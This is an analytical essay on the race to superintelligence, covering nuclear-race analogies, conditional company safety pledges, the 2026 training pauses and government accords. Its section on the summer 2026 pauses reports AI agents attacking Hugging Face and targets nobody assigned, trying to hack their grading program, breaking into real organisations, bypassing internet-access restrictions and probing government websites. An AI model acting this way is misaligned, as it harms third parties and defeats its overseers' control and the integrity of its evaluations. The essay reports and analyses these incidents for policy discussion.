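Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would bring three dangers. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: a country that starts a race may lose it, and the race may lead to war. AI could make war more likely if governments under pressure let it make decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its retaliation. Undetected cyberattacks could do the same by leaving each side believing that it would win. A race would also make control of Taiwan more important, because so many advanced chips come from there.

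The third danger, losing control of the technology itself, is new. Racing makes it worse by taking time and money away from safety work and by making countries more secretive. Secrecy would make it harder for countries to study the problem together and give the public less chance to debate the risk.

The new danger also creates a common interest. In the Cold War, each superpower could gain if the other's weapons failed, but no country gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend that countries share what they learn about controlling AI, even if they can't agree to slow down. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

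Sharing of this kind needs no inspectors, which makes it more practical than a moratorium. But a government might keep some methods for controlling AI systems to itself because they also make the systems more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Shared methods help only if they work and the recipient takes the time to use them, which a country in a close race may not do.

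### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear weapons don't act on their own, so governments could build thousands of them and still avoid disaster by not using them. Deterrence gave each side a reason not to. But just building or testing a superintelligence could cause a disaster. A threat of retaliation can't deter an accident, and it may have no effect on an AI system that its developers no longer control.

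AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb, but the country still needed years and huge factories to produce the plutonium. A thief who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it. Nuclear material was scarce enough for inspectors to count, but chips may not stay scarce for as long.

The superpowers also had more time to adapt than governments may have with AI. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. The INF Treaty took another 24 years. Governments may have to agree on AI inspections before a comparable crisis convinces them of the need.

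Finally, historians can study only the races that people survived. The absence of a nuclear war might mean that deterrence and arms control worked well, or that both superpowers were lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year of the Cold War, the world would have had a 64% chance of avoiding one for 45 years. At 2% a year, the chance would still have been 40%.

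## Observed behaviour of AI companies and governments

During 2026, several AI companies paused work, rewrote their safety promises or asked governments to slow the whole industry. They had billions of dollars at stake, unlike students in laboratory experiments, but they also chose what to reveal about themselves. An act of restraint is easier to judge if we know what the company or government promised, on what condition, what it gave up and whether outsiders could check.

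### Is there a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of an AI race carries risks in addition to those of a real race. As evidence of real competition, they cited companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Competition between American companies is now easy to see. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Phone manufacturers also hurry to release products, but AI companies would be in a race if being first brought a large advantage.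 Some of the people involved expect AI to speed up its own development, which could give the leader that advantage. A Google executive said in September that the company was seeing early signs of such a speed-up.

It is harder to say whether governments are racing, though American leaders and executives often talk as if they are. Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also point out that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race.

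The evidence on China's aims is mixed. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the country uses AI, not for reaching superintelligence first. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which would make a decisive lead harder to protect. But a company that is behind may give its models away to win users from the leader. Some Chinese executives also have larger ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

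In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it is implausible to assume an opponent is certain to race, and that a country can influence whether its opponent does. This matters in a stag hunt, where a country can choose restraint without being certain that its rival will too. However, even good evidence that China isn't racing today wouldn't show what it would do if the United States stopped, because a country content to follow a leader might try to overtake one that paused.

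### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

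It gave up that commitment in February 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company now promises to delay development in only two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, roughly those able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
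- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a close race with one careless competitor, which is where developers give up the most safety in most of the contest models. The second promise also applies only if every competitor is careful. If Anthropic had three competitors, and each independently had a 70% chance of providing strong evidence of safety, there would be only a 34% chance that all three did. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises require clear or strong evidence, so when Anthropic is uncertain, it is usually free to continue.

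Outsiders can check part of this. Anthropic says it will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and ask outside experts to comment publicly on reports that call for external review. About once a year, a third party will review whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The appendix that contains the two promises doesn't define a significant lead, and Anthropic decides whether it has one. The appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

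Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the reasoning in the game-theoretic models. But Anthropic also says that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

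Another possible reason is a perverse incentive in the old policy, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could force Anthropic into expensive precautions or a pause, which gave it a reason not to do so. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who pushed for the change writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In Schelling's terms, Anthropic had never tied its hands, which it could have done by signing a contract to pay a large sum if it continued without the safeguards.

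Anthropic's main competitors have had similar clauses. OpenAI reserved the right, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

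OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's, because everyone can see a rival release a model, while only Anthropic knows how far ahead it believes it is. But when several companies have clauses like these, one company's weak safeguards can allow the others to weaken theirs. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 9, 8 and 5 out of 10, and each may relax its own to just above the weakest rival's. The first two could both drop to just above 5 without breaking a promise. They would be following the least cooperative member of the group, like the students who cooperated conditionally in public goods experiments.

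### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them.

OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the pause covered two weeks of the training that prepares models for release, and that the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)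 that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

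None of these pauses depended on rivals pausing too. This is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no company dares to stop alone. But the pauses were short, and a company willing to pause for two weeks may not be willing to pause for two years. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, but that is different from confirming that training has stopped.

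The timing suggests that incidents were the main cause. This is consistent with Tan's model, in which warning shots fail, because OpenAI learned that its own systems were less safe than it had believed, as well as how bad a catastrophe could be. In Tan's formula, with a deployment cost of 10, if the chance that an AI is safe falls from 80% to 50%, the value at which deploying first becomes worthwhile rises from 12.5 to 20. An accident can therefore make the company responsible for it more careful without having much effect on its rivals.

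Even the trigger for a single pause can be unclear. The Press Trust of India (2026) attributed the September pause to an agent that had bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press (2026) linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

### Pledges to slow down

In September Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, with a link to an initiative called "Pacing the Frontier". He wanted a slowdown because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable group of agents might do. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

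Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, but not to slowing down by any particular amount. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and supported restrictions on selling it advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

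Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Musk then said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse but do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's (2026) *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed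 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Altman's pledge is the best example of one company matching another's restraint. Amodei has long argued that this can happen, and calls it a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He gives no figures to support this. OpenAI might also have admitted evaluators anyway, since Altman said it had already been discussing a slower pace for weeks.

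Admitting evaluators also requires fairly little sacrifice, because a company can do it without slowing down. That makes it a sensible first step, like sending a stranger a few dollars in a trust game, but weak evidence that the company would accept a long delay. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The following month METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This finding supports Amodei's warning, so publishing it did little to test whether evaluators can publish things a company would rather hide. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not given them full employee-like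 access, partly to protect intellectual property.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no safety incident had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

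If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival is three months, the six-week postponement is about half of it. The effective delay is shorter because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledges will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The same article reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Those transfers might matter more than the postponement, since they could still affect the balance between speed and safety after January.

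*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, asks how anybody outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. No outsider saw the original date or will see training begin. The post's own evidence partly answers the question. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its sale of shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors therefore had some reason to believe that the company had moved a date, but not that it had done so for the reasons Amodei gave.

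Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. Research can continue with the previous model during the wait, so the real delay depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it would double the speed, 14 days of work with the old model would take 7 days with the new one, so the wait would delay research by 7 days.

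| How much the new model speeds up research | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore has little effect on gradual progress, but causes a delay of nearly its full length when each model is far better at research than the last. This makes it quite a good way to slow an intelligence explosion, if it is long enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He imagines that dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away once AI can improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would then delay those capabilities by at most 84 days, while six of 90 days would delay them by up to a year and a half.

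Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. An embedded evaluator could check these decisions, but some would be difficult to judge. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

### Who should set the limits?

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

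OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text, with lower values being better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the next two words in a text, its perplexity on them is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would also cover improvements from better algorithms.

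OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures from internal code that outsiders can't check. It didn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman had gone over three proposals the industry had discussed with his staff, and says agreement between the companies is likely to be difficult.

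Amodei instead wants a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. Critics see self-interest in this. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complained that such rules would let established companies write the regulations and keep newcomers out. That may be part of the motive, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company might also welcome binding rules because it would prefer a slower race.

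Anthropic accepted 14 days but wants 60 to 90 for everyone, which fits both explanations. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would sincerely prefer everyone to wait 90 days but would refuse to do it alone. A company that only wanted good publicity would also ask for a demanding law that it didn't expect to pass. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to see how the company behaved when such a law had a real chance of passing, for example whether its lobbyists tried to weaken it.

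### What governments have done

The American government has encouraged some precautions but refused to slow AI down. Trump claimed in September that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, and Rendall and colleagues note that his administration had shown little concern about whether people could control superintelligence. Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*).

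He made that promise on the day that he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee the accord. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no legal penalty. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, but it could improve information about what they are doing, and Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

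Trump's refusal could mean that he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely (a prisoner's dilemma), that he expects the United States to win (deadlock), or that he doesn't want to make concessions before negotiating with China (an ordinary bargaining tactic). His public statements fit all three.

Four days before the accord, the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, which it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names are slight evidence that superintelligence matters more to Washington than to Beijing, but the difference may only reflect diplomatic caution.

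Two governments would give up little by setting up a channel to report AI accidents to each other, and neither would have to slow down. If one country's AI system escaped control and attacked the other country, the channel could prevent a war by letting the first government quickly explain what had happened. But each government decides what to report, and reporting an accident could expose a secret project. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, officials in Moscow denied it for 13 years. A government caught hiding an accident might also not be believed the next time it gave a warning.

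American policy still combines these talks with restrictions on China's technology, as Amodei recommends. A Chinese official could see this as an offer to slow the race while the United States stays ahead.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

Companies might slow down because of their rivals' actions, a safety incident, existing or expected laws, or a desire for publicity. The table shows why each explanation is hard to rule out.

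| Act | Rivals | Safety incident | Law and politics | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI says it often didn't know rivals' standards | Its agents had escaped control | Lawsuits or new rules might follow | It had a reputation to repair |
| Promises to admit evaluators | Altman followed Amodei | Both companies had had incidents | Volunteers might influence later rules | Anthropic was preparing to sell shares |
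| Anthropic's six-week delay | OpenAI had already paused | Amodei says there was none | He was proposing legislation | He announced it 11 days after the shares began trading |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed together | It followed the summer's attacks | A voluntary accord might forestall a law | It gave companies a public show of responsibility |

Anthropic mentioned its delay in the October prospectus, so a wish to impress investors after the November listing can't explain the decision, although it might explain the timing of the essay. Amodei had already asked for governments to have powers over dangerous models in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so the Hugging Face attack in July can't be the only reason for his later proposals. The rise of about 8% in Anthropic's share price on the morning of the announcement doesn't show that investors approved of the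 delay, because an important stock index was due to add the company that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares.

To measure the effect of incidents, a researcher would want to compare companies that had one with otherwise similar companies that didn't. Google doesn't seem to be a suitable comparison. It kept releasing models throughout the autumn, but it might still have delayed other work, as Anthropic did when it released new models on 9 November while delaying the training of its next one. Google also has other large businesses to pay for its research, so it would probably have behaved differently from the companies that had incidents even if there had been none.

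There are also too few companies to establish a pattern statistically. Suppose that two of the five leading developers had a serious incident, and that only those two paused. Even this pattern, the clearest possible, would have a one in ten chance of arising if two companies had paused at random, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five. That wouldn't meet the usual standard of statistical significance, even if the companies didn't differ in any other way. The companies also influence each other, so their decisions aren't independent.

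The available cases are also a biased sample. Companies have good reason to announce a pause but little reason to disclose that they considered pausing and decided to continue. If they considered pausing 30 times, paused 3 times and published only those 3 cases, it would look to outsiders as if they paused every time they considered it.

Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem by keeping dated records of planned training runs, safety concerns and the decisions that followed, including decisions to continue. Companies would have to hand over their plans before knowing whether they would change them. Evaluators could publish the totals later without revealing when any particular model was due.
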